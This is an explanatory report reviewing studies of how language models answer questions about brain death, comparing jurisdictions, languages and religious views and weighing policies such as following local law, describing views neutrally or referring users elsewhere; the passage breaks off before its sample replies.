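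*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, in 91 languages. It separated questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those in mathematics, from "region-conditional" questions, whose answer depends on the place. The voting age and the legal definition of death are both region-conditional. The models answered each question in its original language and in an English translation. The table shows the percentage they got right.

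| Model | Same answer everywhere: original language | Same answer everywhere: English | Answer depends on place: original language | Answer depends on place: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 77.7 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 75.9 | 67.7 |

Translating the questions into English lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.2 points when the answer depended on location, but by only one point when it did not. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, lost almost nothing on either kind of question. The original language may have helped Claude guess the country. But the translation may also have made legal terms less precise, since GPT-5.5 produced it and people did not check all of it.

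Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer a region-conditional question wrongly because it used the wrong jurisdiction, and they leave these questions out when estimating which facts the models lack. Their results suggest that even strong models make many mistakes about local rules, but they don't show how many come from assuming the wrong country.

### Questions about unconscious patients

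Two studies are more closely related to brain death. For *Assessing the Accuracy of ChatGPT in Answering Questions*, Bagnato, Boccagni and Bonavita (2025) wrote 57 questions that relatives often ask about patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness, such as the vegetative state. They put each question to GPT-4o and o1 once in English and once in Italian, then graded the answers.

| Grade | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Italian | o1, English | o1, Italian |
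|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 45 | 37 | 47 | 45 |
| Correct but incomplete | 8 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Partly correct, with significant errors | 3 | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Incorrect and potentially misleading | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both models made significant errors more often in Italian. With only 57 questions, the overall difference between languages could be due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o's answers about clinical facts. One of GPT-4o's two worst answers was about whether an EEG can show that a patient is conscious, which a relative might ask about a patient with suspected brain death.

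The study shows that a model can be less accurate in one language than in another, even when the correct answer is the same in both. Bagnato and colleagues graded the answers against medical evidence and best practice, not Italian statutes, so the study does not test knowledge of local law.

*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025) tested models with ten questions on each of 13 American Academy of Neurology guidelines, including the one on brain death. The researchers asked each question four times. GPT-4o answered 60 per cent of all the questions correctly, the best result for a model without search. When it could search the guidelines, it reached 87 per cent. A version of Llama 3.1 that searched the web reached 67 per cent.

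Brain death was among the topics the models handled best, but some of their errors would matter in patient care. One answer relied on the 2010 American protocol, and another gave the minimum body temperature for testing as 32 °C instead of 36 °C. In one case, a model failed to account for the patient's breathing, which rules out brain death.

Only answers that followed the American standard counted as correct in this study. The researchers also told the models to use trusted sources such as the American Academy of Neurology, so the models did not have to work out which country's rules applied. A high score therefore does not show whether a model knows that Britain requires two sets of tests. The improvement from searching the guidelines is more useful to other countries, because any hospital can load its own protocol. Even with the guidelines, GPT-4o answered 82 per cent of patient cases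 correctly, compared with 92 per cent of factual questions.

### How far these results apply to the definition of death

Newer releases have superseded most of the models in these studies, including every model in the table below from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

| Study | Models tested | Main gap as evidence about brain death |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Suresh | GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, DeepSeek-Chat | No questions about death |
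| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash and open-weight models, of which Gemma 4 31B did best | Multiple choice, so a model could not ask where the user was |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 32B and 4B, Baichuan-M2 32B, Huatuo-o1 7B, Llama 3 8B | Clinical guidelines, not law |
| Hisada and colleagues | GPT-4.1, LLM-jp-3.1 | Tested general medical advice |
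| Bagnato and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1 | Patients who are legally alive everywhere |
| Masanneck and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and three versions of Llama | One country's standard |

Newer models probably answer questions about brain death more accurately, so accuracy scores from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to current models. The tendency to assume a country may be more persistent, because better medical and legal information doesn't reveal where the user is. More detail about American law can also make a wrong answer more convincing to someone in Leeds. Developers could fix this by training models to ask which country the user is in, but it is not known whether they have done so for questions about death.

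Models may also handle brain death differently from the topics in the audit. Most people know that tax rules vary between countries, and ordinary training text will include many comparisons of them. Far fewer people know that the legal definition of death varies, and much of what is written about it presents one country's definition as a medical fact. A model could therefore be more likely to give a single answer about death than about tax. But models may be more careful when a user is grieving, and only a direct test can show which effect is stronger.

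### A direct test

Such a test could use a single message from a patient's child:

> My father is on a ventilator after a brain haemorrhage. The doctors have finished every test the hospital requires and say he is brain dead. We have said no to organ donation. His faith taught him that a person is alive until the heart stops. Is he legally dead, and can the hospital turn off the ventilator if we object?

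The details about donation and faith make no difference to his legal status in some places and decide it in others. Local lawyers and doctors would need to agree on the correct answers before the test began. On the law as it stands in December 2026, the answers would be roughly these:

| Place | Is he legally dead? | Can the hospital turn off the ventilator? |
|---|---|---|
| London | Yes | Yes, usually after giving the family some time |
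| Columbus, Ohio | Yes | Usually; the state has no accommodation law |
| Newark, New Jersey | No, because of his beliefs | Not on the grounds that he is dead |
| Tel Aviv | Yes | Not until his heart stops, because of his beliefs |
| Osaka | No, because the family declined donation | Depends on the rules for ending a living patient's treatment |
| Chennai | Yes under the transplant act, if the medical board has certified it | Unclear; the national guidelines contradict themselves |

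Researchers would write the message in English, Japanese, Hebrew, Tamil and Spanish. Spanish is a useful check because it is not the main language of any of the six places. Each language would have seven versions, one for each place and one with no location. If a model answered each of the 35 versions ten times, the 350 answers would be few enough to score by hand.

This would fill a gap between two existing designs. Wang and Suresh varied the language but never stated the place. *Place Matters* (2025) put the same legal questions to models for Los Angeles, London and Sydney, but only in English. It named cities because some answers depend on local rules. A test on death should also name cities, because Newark and Columbus have different rules and "the United States" covers both. *Place Matters* also required the model to cite and summarise a specific law, which would let scorers catch correct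 answers based on invented statutes.

When the message states the place, scorers would check the answers about death and the ventilator separately, because a model could be right that the father is dead in Tel Aviv but wrong about the ventilator. They could then compare answers across languages. A good model would give the same answers about Osaka in all five languages, but different answers about Osaka and London. A model that answered "yes, he is dead" every time would look consistent but be wrong about Newark and Osaka.

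When the message leaves out the place, scorers would record whether the model:

- asks where the father is before giving a legal answer;
- explains that the law varies and covers several places;
- uses one country's rules and says so;
- uses one country's rules without saying so;
- gives a general answer that fits no particular country.

If the model responds by asking for a location, the researchers would name one of the six places and score the next answer, because asking helps little if the model then doesn't use the reply.

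Researchers could use a scoring rule from *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information. The rule marks a response down for relying on American agencies or laws when the user has given no sign of being in the United States, unless the response prominently says its information is American or tells the user to check local rules. Researchers could also use *WildSEEK*'s list of such signs, which includes dollar amounts and Medicare, to remove hints about location from the message. They would need to check the spelling too, since "haemorrhage" suggests Britain and "hemorrhage" the United States.

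"Yes, he is dead" is correct in both London and Columbus, so it would not show which country's rules the model had assumed. Asking how many examinations the law requires would help, because the British and American answers differ. A question about what time of death doctors should record could also show whether the model still relied on Britain's old rule. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) proposes similar comparisons between regional editions of medical guidance and between older and newer versions.

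Researchers should run the test both in the chat apps that families use and through the APIs that developers use. An app may add the user's location or an instruction to be brief to the prompt, and in Wang and Suresh's audit, brevity alone made the models less likely to mention that other countries have different rules.

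## How models handle religious and moral disagreement about medicine

At a hospital in Columbus, Ohio, one family may accept that a relative diagnosed with brain death has died, while another family given the same diagnosis believes that a person is alive until the heart stops. Ohio law treats both patients as dead, so a consumer assistant that knows their location can give both families the same legal answer. But the families also want to know what to do next, which depends partly on what they believe.

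Pluralistic alignment means designing models to represent or adapt to differing values instead of giving everyone the same answer. Most research on it is about politics or everyday morality, but a few studies cover medicine, religion and patients' choices.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025), in *VITAL*, use a framework that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. It describes three forms of pluralism:

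- *Overton pluralism* means presenting the range of reasonable views in one answer. Asked whether a brain-dead man is really dead, a model would explain that the law in most places counts him as dead, that some rabbis and Muslim scholars consider him alive while his heart beats, and that some philosophers accept the legal rule but doubt that he is biologically dead.
- *Steerable pluralism* means adapting to a view the user has stated. If the man's daughter writes that he followed a rabbi who held that death comes when the heart stops, the model would help her act on that belief, perhaps by listing what to ask the hospital.
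- *Distributional pluralism* means matching the spread of views in a population. In Ludka and colleagues' survey, about 42 per cent of Americans agreed that a hospital should have to continue treatment when a family rejects the diagnosis. If researchers put that question to a model many times, it would agree about 42 per cent of the time.

Distributional pluralism could help a researcher predict how people will answer a survey, but it is a poor way to advise a family. If 100 families asked whether the hospital should continue treatment, 42 would get one answer and 58 the other, regardless of what they believed. Somebody would also have to choose which population the model should match, and Ohioans, Americans and Orthodox Jews would give different results.

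Before language models existed, bioethicists had a similar argument over a proposal to predict what an unconscious patient would want from what similar people want. Mugu recounts in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* that critics thought this disrespected patients by relying on statistics instead of their own preferences. Earp and colleagues later proposed a predictor that uses the patient's own past treatment decisions. That is an improvement, but a patient's earlier decision about surgery is weak evidence of whether he believed that someone whose heart is beating is still alive.

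The other two forms are more useful to a family, though both can mislead. A model that adapts too readily may tell the daughter that the hospital must follow her father's belief, which is true in Newark but not in Columbus. With Overton pluralism, a developer must decide which views are reasonable and how much space to give each.

### How well older models covered disagreements about health

Shetty and colleagues built the VITAL dataset to test all three forms on health questions. It contains about 13,000 short descriptions of situations and more than 5,000 multiple-choice questions, which the researchers took from existing surveys, polls and collections of moral dilemmas. They used a language model to pick out the items about health. People who checked a tenth of the dataset judged about 80 per cent of those items to be health-related. One situation is "donating a kidney when i have only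 one", and one question is whether it is appropriate to engineer animals to grow organs for transplant.

| Form | Items | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 1,649 | Respond to a situation | Percentage of the relevant values its answer covers |
| Steerable | 15,340 | Answer from a given viewpoint | Percentage of answers that keep to the viewpoint |
| Distributional | 1,857 | Choose between answers to a poll question or dilemma | Distance between the model's spread of answers and the expected one |

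The distance in the last row is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* is the population's spread of answers, *Q* is the model's, and *M* is the average of the two, then

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 when the two spreads of answers are identical and 1 when they share no answers. Suppose 42 per cent of a population would require the hospital to continue treatment and 58 per cent would not. A model that split its answers evenly would have a distance of about 0.07. A model that always said the hospital could stop would have a distance of about 0.50, even though it agreed with the majority.

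Shetty and colleagues tested eight models with four methods. The table shows the Overton results for the versions already trained to follow human preferences.

| Method | How it works | Values covered, from worst model to best |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | No added instruction | 19–39% |
| Prompting | An instruction to reflect diverse views | 23–41% |
| Mixture of experts | The main model picks one of six specialised models and bases its answer on that model's reply | 19–28% |
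| Modular Pluralism | The main model summarises replies from all six | 15–25% |

Modular Pluralism was designed for this task, but prompting with a simple instruction outperformed it in all eight models. On the kidney question, the prompted answer included the point that cultural or religious beliefs might make donation taboo, while the Modular Pluralism answer was mostly advice to consider one's health and consult a professional.

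The scoring exaggerates the difference somewhat. An automatic checker compared each sentence with each value, which favoured longer answers, and Modular Pluralism's answers were usually shorter. Human judges also rated it more favourably than GPT-4 did. But even the best result in the table left out about three in five relevant values.

The simpler methods also did best at keeping to a given viewpoint. Modular Pluralism was more competitive at matching a population, but models that had not yet had preference training often came closest without any special method. Preference training made the models concentrate on fewer answers. Gemma 7B's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability across the possible answers, fell from 1.54 to 0.33.

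These results come from older models (Llama 2 and 3, Gemma, Qwen2.5 and the ChatGPT of the time), and current models probably cover more views. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models understated how much countries differ on moral issues such as euthanasia, but it tested only very small models, so it is even weaker evidence about current ones.

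A model's answer may sound balanced but leave out the view of a family that rejects brain death. It could cover the medical facts, the cost of intensive care and the benefits of organ donation without mentioning that anyone considers the patient alive. A developer can check for this by listing the views an answer should include before testing the model, as Shetty and colleagues did.

### Whether models bring up religion

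A model can adapt to a family's religion only if someone mentions it. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models bring up religion on their own when people ask for personal or ethical advice.

Software extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, and two language models and then human reviewers cut these to 205. Another 138 came from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources. None of the questions was supposed to mention religion directly. Examples include how to support a mother who has lost her child and what happens after we die.

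The researchers then asked 1,125 Americans how strongly they would expect an answer to each question to refer to religion. The average rating was around "maybe". For the final benchmark, the researchers kept the 150 questions where people's expectations and the models' behaviour differed most.

Wingate and colleagues put each question once to 27 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no added instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the answers, including its own. The grading was meant to count any reference to a religious idea, practice or leader, such as a suggestion to pray or talk to an imam. Only about one answer in 12 contained such a reference. Most models averaged close to one in ten. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often, which the researchers suggest may be because xAI trained it on posts from the social network X.

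The average overstates how common the omission is, because the researchers chose the questions with the widest gap. They had also used models to filter the questions, telling them to keep only those where a good answer would probably include religion. The survey asked people to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", and they might reasonably expect something different from a chatbot.

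Some of the omissions are also debatable. One of the researchers' examples of leaving religion out is GPT-5.4's answer that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old. In another example, GPT-5.4 scored zero even though it suggested talking to a "spiritual advisor."

The paper contradicts itself about grief, the topic most relevant here. Its abstract says that models rarely mention religion in answers about grief, but its results section lists grief among the topics where they mention it more. It is therefore unclear whether models mention religion more or less often to bereaved users than to others.

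Still, the main finding is plausible, and it would matter for brain death because religious belief can change a patient's legal position. Suppose a woman in Newark writes that doctors want to test her husband for brain death and asks what will happen. She may not mention that he is an Orthodox Jew, because she has no reason to think it matters legally. If the assistant doesn't raise religion either, she may not learn about New Jersey's religious exemption until after the doctors have declared him dead.

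Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that developers may worry about seeming to promote religion. They suggest that a model could ask whether the user wants a religious perspective, or mention clergy as one source of support. With brain death, the assistant has a practical reason to ask about beliefs, and an atheist family can answer no in a few seconds. The assistant could ask, "Did your husband have beliefs about when a person dies? In New Jersey, this can affect what the doctors may do."

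### Agreement with doctors about patients' choices

Mugu's October 2025 study compared language models with doctors on patient autonomy, the principle that patients should make their own medical decisions. The researchers wrote 44 short cases with yes-or-no answers. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain is alert but refuses treatment, and the question is whether the ambulance crew should take him to hospital anyway. Five doctors answered each case, and the researchers used the majority answer as the standard.

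They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which two sides agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). A score of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Cases matching the doctors, before | Kappa, before | Cases matching the doctors, after | Kappa, after |
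|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 | 0.73 |

The models did poorly at first, but they agreed with one another almost as much as the doctors did (0.73 versus 0.77). Asking a second chatbot would therefore have been a poor way to check the first.

The "after" columns show the results after the researchers revised the prompts, for instance by adding examples or rephrasing the questions. They kept revising until they could not remove any more disagreements, using the same 44 cases throughout, so the improvement may not carry over to new cases.

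Some of the rephrased questions also hinted at the answer. In one case, a teacher brings a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needs surgery but is not an emergency. Gemini answered yes when asked whether the surgeon could proceed. ChatGPT then rewrote the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", and Gemini answered no, because the girl's parents had not agreed.

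A family could run into the same problem by asking "Can they turn off my husband's ventilator?", which sounds like a medical question. They could make the legal and religious issues explicit by asking "Does the hospital have the legal authority to turn off his ventilator if his religion says he is alive?", but only if they already understood those issues.

None of the cases concerned brain death or religion. Seven were about patients who refuse treatment, whereas a family that rejects brain death usually wants treatment to continue. The right to refuse treatment does not imply a right to demand it, so a model could do well on these cases and still be wrong about brain death.

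Agreement with doctors would also be a questionable goal here because, as Bernat found, clinicians accept brain death far more readily than philosophers do. Training a model to match a panel of doctors could make it more accurate about the tests, but could also teach it to treat a family's objection as a misunderstanding to correct. A panel judging answers about brain death should include chaplains and people who have been through such a dispute.

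### What developers tell their models to do

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

On contested questions, the default is to answer objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because they would probably like to hear it. Suppose a woman writes, "His heart is beating, so he's alive, isn't he?" Her question suggests which answer she hopes for, but she hasn't asked for a particular perspective. She would be asking for one if she wanted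 the model to explain what her rabbi would say.

It is less clear what the model should do if she only mentions that the family is Orthodox. Under the new Spec, models should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. Her religion is a good reason to mention rabbis, but not an instruction to agree that her husband is alive. In Newark, however, an objective answer about his legal status has to take his beliefs into account, so a model that treated religion only as a matter of perspective would get the law wrong.

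The provisions on law in OpenAI's Model Spec do not settle which country's definition of death a model should use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the rules nobody can override now put more emphasis on not "violating applicable laws". This limits what a model may do, but a model that wrongly tells a family in Osaka that their father is legally dead has probably broken no law.

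The honesty principle is more helpful. Models should be truthful about their knowledge and uncertainty, so a model that has no information about the patient's location should disclose that instead of presenting the definition of death from its default jurisdiction as the answer.

Under the Spec, models should also follow "relevant social and professional norms", in Newsroom America's words. This gives little guidance when the norms conflict. For example, neurologists in Ohio generally regard a brain-dead patient as dead, but the patient's religious community may expect everyone to treat him as alive.

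For distressed users, the relevant values are human agency and care, which includes attending to people's circumstances. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says a model can help people consider what they might later regret, but should not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. A mother who says she cannot let her son go may accept his death in a few days. The assistant can tell her that she could ask the hospital for more time, but it should not start explaining organ donation on the assumption that she will accept his death.

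Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach models how to handle difficult cases. Questions about brain death are difficult because honesty, care and respect for the family's choices can call for different replies. Mowshowitz also criticises OpenAI for cutting material on kindness and love for humanity as though these were matters of style, and a bereaved parent would probably notice if a model's kindness were only a style.

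Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes how they should act and why. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. Emphasizing virtue may suit situations no rule anticipated. But two people of good character could disagree about whether to raise religion with a grieving stranger, so it does not settle the question either.

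Wingate and colleagues read the constitution and the October 2025 version of the Model Spec and found almost no mention of religion in either. They argue that the models' silence about religion may therefore be an unintended effect of training, and they recommend that developers adopt an explicit policy on religion. For brain death, such a policy could specify when models should ask about a patient's beliefs and how to keep those beliefs separate from the law.

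A written policy would not guarantee that a model follows it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and adds that only using the models can show how closely they follow it.

### Stating the law and the belief separately

Presenting several views can make a settled legal fact sound like an opinion. Suppose doctors in Columbus have completed the tests for brain death and declared a man dead, and his son asks an assistant whether this is right. If it replies that "some people would consider him dead", the son may think that the hospital needs his agreement before it can turn off the ventilator. He may also wait for his father to recover. Surveys show that many people already misunderstand the legal status of brain death, so vague answers could do harm.

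The assistant can avoid this by stating the law and the belief separately: "Under Ohio law, your father is dead. Some religious traditions teach that a person is alive until the heart stops, and you may believe that too." Both statements can be true, because the first is about the criterion the state uses and the second is about what people believe death is.

The assistant should also explain that, if the doctors did the tests properly, the father will not regain consciousness or breathe on his own. If it says only that he is *legally* dead, the son may take this as a technicality and hope that his father will wake up. Someone who believes that life lasts until the heart stops can accept this prognosis without giving up that belief.

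In places such as New Jersey and Israel, the assistant must also explain how the belief affects what the hospital may do. Where the law is unclear, as in India when a family declines donation, the assistant should say so, because calling the law settled would mislead the family.

A believer may still object that this treats the law as fact and religion as opinion. Someone who thinks that life lasts until the heart stops considers it a fact that the father is alive and Ohio law is wrong. The assistant does not have to decide who is right. It can say what Ohio law counts as death and what the family's rabbi or imam teaches, as long as the son understands that the hospital will follow Ohio law.

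## How clinical and consumer systems should answer

The developer of an AI system that answers questions about death has to decide whose definition it uses. The system could apply one international standard to everyone, follow the law where the patient is, adopt the user's belief, describe the main views without choosing between them, or decline to answer and refer the user to someone else. Each policy works well for some questions and badly for others.

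### The case for and against each policy

If medical AI followed one international standard, such as the World Brain Death Project's definition, it would give the same answer for a patient in Osaka as for one in Ohio with the same injury. Developers would have only one text to check and update. This policy suits questions about what has happened to the brain and whether the patient can recover, because those answers are the same in every country. But countries do not have to adopt the international definition, so an assistant that relied on it would tell some families that a legally living relative is dead. Fitzsimmons and colleagues argue that even within the United States, the national medical guideline conflicts with state law. *Death pluralism* adds, much as Robert Veatch did, that doctors' expertise on the brain does not establish that a person without a working brain is dead.

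The law of the place where the patient is determines the date of death and what the hospital may do next. Using that law also gives everyone at the bedside the same answer, whatever language they write in. But if a woman in London asks about her father in Chennai, her phone's location would point the assistant to the wrong law. Even when the assistant knows where the patient is, the law may be unclear, as it is in India when a family declines donation. A purely legal answer can also leave out what the user wants to know. A man who asks whether his brother is dead may want to know whether to pray for his recovery or mourn him.

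An assistant that answers according to the asker's belief takes beliefs about death seriously, and many clinicians have some sympathy with this approach. *Death pluralism* cites a survey of health professionals in France, Spain and the United States, in which 49 per cent thought doctors should not stop a brain-dead patient's ventilator against the wishes of the family or the patient, and 41 per cent thought they should not declare death against those wishes. But the asker is not the patient, and in *Call for Uniform Brain Death Standard*, the neurologist Leon Epstein argues that requests for accommodation must rest on the patient's values, not the relatives'. Two sisters with different beliefs would also get opposite answers about whether the same man is dead. The assistant could also be wrong if it guessed a belief from the asker's religion. In a survey of rabbis that *Death pluralism* cites,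 about one in four did not accept that brain death is death.

A family about to meet the doctors needs to know whether the hospital can turn off the ventilator that evening. A neutral survey of religious, philosophical and legal views wouldn't tell them. It would suit a student writing an essay, because it describes the dispute honestly without imposing a definition, and the system can write it without knowing where the user is.

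There are also good reasons to refuse. An assistant cannot examine the patient or read the chart, and a wrong answer could do serious harm. Many people would also rather hear from a clinician. *When is a person dead?* (Sarti, Honarmand and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 2,000 Canadians in which 51 per cent wanted information about death and how doctors determine it from their own health professional, and 43 per cent wanted that professional to give them something in writing. But a family may be asking an assistant because they did not understand the doctors or do not trust them. If the assistant only tells them to ask their doctor, they go back no better prepared. They may not know that a chaplain or a lawyer could help, or how little time they have.

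When a system refuses to answer, people are also left to rely on whatever else they find online. *Determinants of organ donation knowledge and attitudes among university students in Oman* (Altuntas, Akbulut and Kucukakcali, 2026) analysed a survey of 2,125 students, 84 per cent of whom got their information about organ donation from online sources and social networks. Although 71 per cent had heard of brain death, only 13 per cent knew that it is irreversible.

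### The same questions under each policy

Five example requests show the differences. An Orthodox Jewish man in New York asks, "Is my brother dead?" after doctors have finished testing his brother for brain death. Another man asks the same question in New Jersey, where doctors are about to finish the tests on his brother. Someone who gives no location asks, "Can they stop the ventilator without our consent?" A healthy woman asks, "If I register as a donor, will I really be dead?" A doctor in London asks for a brain death checklist.

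| Policy | Brother, New York | Brother, New Jersey | Ventilator, no location | Future donor | London doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One international standard | Dead, with no mention of accommodation | Dead, which is wrong if the exemption applies | No answer, since the standard does not settle consent | Yes, with nothing about local rules | One examination, although Britain requires two sets of tests |
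| Law of the place | Dead once the hospital certifies it, with accommodation | Alive if the exemption applies | Asks where the patient is | Yes, under local rules | The British code |
| Asker's belief | Dead or alive, possibly contradicting the death certificate | Right only if the brother shared the belief | Whatever the family thinks should happen | Depends on what she counts as death | No help |
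| Neutral survey | Authorities disagree | Authorities disagree, with the exemption easy to miss | Rules vary | Experts disagree | Several countries' checklists |
| Refusal and referral | Ask the doctors | Ask the doctors, perhaps too late to use the exemption | Ask the hospital | Ask the donor registry | Nothing to use |

Answering according to local law works best, but it doesn't tell the man in New York that rabbis disagree about whether his brother is dead, and it gives the future donor only the legal part of the answer.

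To answer the ventilator question, the assistant needs information about both the location and whether doctors have declared death, because different rules apply before and after the declaration.

### Four statements to keep apart

A better answer starts from local law and adds what is useful in the other policies. It contains up to four statements:

1. *What the doctors found.* This covers the injury, whether the doctors have finished the tests, and whether the patient can recover. The assistant has only the user's account, so it should say "if the tests are complete".
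2. *What the law of that place says.* This covers whether the patient is legally dead and what the hospital may do about the ventilator. Where the law is unsettled, the assistant should say so.
3. *What the person's tradition holds, and where it is divided.* The tradition that matters is the patient's, and the assistant may have to ask what it was.
4. *Whom to ask, and how soon.* This might be the doctor in charge, a rabbi, the hospital's ethics team or a lawyer, with a deadline if there is one.

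*Death pluralism* separates the legal declaration of death from the questions of what death is and how anyone can know it has happened. A father and daughter may both accept the neurologist's findings and still disagree about whether her mother has died.

Separating the statements also limits the damage from a mistake. If a legislature changes the law, the developer has to correct only the legal statement. If the family moves the patient from Manhattan to Newark, the medical findings and the rabbis' disagreement stay the same. A rabbi can correct the assistant's account of Jewish law without casting doubt on the medical findings.

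Systems should word the findings carefully. "He will not wake up or breathe for himself again" is accurate after a correct diagnosis in either Britain or the United States. It is also more useful to a family than "His whole brain has stopped working", which may be untrue if the patient's hypothalamus still releases hormones.

The third statement should leave room for non-religious objections. Ludka and colleagues cite a survey that asked American neurologists about a brain-dead patient who was kept on a ventilator for eight months because the family objected. Sixteen per cent said the patient had not been dead during that time. An atheist who doubts that brain death is death is therefore not simply confused, and an assistant can say that some doctors and philosophers share the doubt. *Death pluralism* proposes that people with well-founded objections should be able to choose the circulatory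 definition of death as long as experts disagree. An assistant can describe that proposal, but should not answer as if it were law.

Not every question needs all four statements, and the order can change. If the hospital plans to turn off the ventilator in an hour, the assistant should begin by saying whom to call.

### What people understand about brain death

Sarti and colleagues gave their Canadian participants two cases. In one, a man met the criteria for brain death after a motorbike crash. In the other, a man's heart had stopped after doctors withdrew support, and a doctor declared him dead five minutes later. Sixty-seven per cent believed the first man was dead, and 81 per cent believed the second was.

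Those who doubted or were unsure most often said they would be more likely to agree if they had more information about how doctors had determined death, could see the brain scans, or heard from a third doctor. An assistant can help a family ask the hospital about the first two. It should not suggest that the family has a right to a third doctor unless local rules grant that right.

People who agree that a brain-dead patient is dead may not know what brain death is. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2004 telephone survey of 1,351 people in Ohio. Eighty-six per cent regarded a brain-dead patient as dead, but 57 per cent said the same of a patient in a coma and 34 per cent of one in a vegetative state. A user who accepts that a relative "is basically dead" may be describing someone who is legally alive everywhere and could recover. The assistant should check what the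 doctors said before it discusses the law on death.

Families of patients declared brain dead are often also unsure what the term means. *Families' understanding of brain death* reports on 403 families of patients who could have donated organs. Staff had told 96 per cent of them that their relative was brain dead, but only 28 per cent could give a completely correct definition.

People also misjudge what the law allows. In *Individual characteristics influencing the general population's level of knowledge of end-of-life practices*, 34 per cent of Canadian participants thought a legal practice in one of the cases was illegal, and 39 per cent mistook continuous sedation for medical assistance in dying. A family could therefore think a hospital is about to commit a crime when it is following ordinary practice.

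A short explanation helps some people, but not everyone. After watching the video in Ludka and colleagues' survey, one in eight participants still thought a brain-dead person could wake up, and one in nine thought such a person could breathe without a machine. Participants answered the survey at home, so relatives in an intensive care unit may well take in less.

Ludka and colleagues also compare their participants with the Canadians. After the video, 81 per cent of the Americans identified a brain-dead patient as dead, compared with 67 per cent of Canadians who had seen no video. This is weak evidence that the video worked, because the two groups answered different questions. The Americans had to say whether the patient was dead *under current law*, while the Canadians had to say whether they believed he was dead, and someone can answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

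### Words that help and words that mislead

Doctors often avoid the word "death". *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings* analysed conversations about critically ill infants. In 33 meetings where death came up, clinicians referred to it 275 times but used "die", "death", "dying" or "stillborn" in only 5 per cent of those references. Families used these words three times as often. After one doctor used 350 words to describe a baby's slowing heart, her mother replied, "I want you to say it." The study suggests that a language model trained to be gentle could also fail people by avoiding these words, although it did not concern brain death.

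Familiar medical terms can mislead too. Relias Media warns that "life support" is a confusing name for machines attached to someone who has died, and that families may take "brain death" to mean that the person is still alive. An assistant can say "ventilator" instead of "life support", because it is accurate whatever the patient's legal status. The family will keep hearing "brain death" from staff, so the assistant has to explain that term.

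The review *Organ donation* advises professionals to say "death" instead of "brain death", and "deceased" instead of "patient", to help relatives accept what has happened. This is good advice in London after the second set of tests, but in Osaka those words would be false before a legal determination. The advice also treats acceptance as the goal, whereas an assistant should try to make sure people understand, including those who will still object.

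People may confuse brain death with a vegetative state even when given a plain definition. Tan, Cruse and colleagues (2026), in *Willing to Donate?*, asked 505 people in Britain to imagine that a relative's brain was "dead and will never recover", and told them that this was called brain death and that the relative had died. Several participants still confused the two. An assistant should therefore state the difference: "This is different from a coma or a vegetative state. People in those conditions are alive, and some recover."

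The 2023 American guideline, as Guideline Central reproduces it, recommends clear, concise and supportive communication in simple terms. According to NEJM Clinician, the AAN also wants doctors to explain the injury, the tests and the legal meaning of brain death before they begin testing. An assistant can help a family prepare for that conversation while there may still be time to act on the patient's beliefs.

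### Two model replies

For the man in New York, the reply could be:

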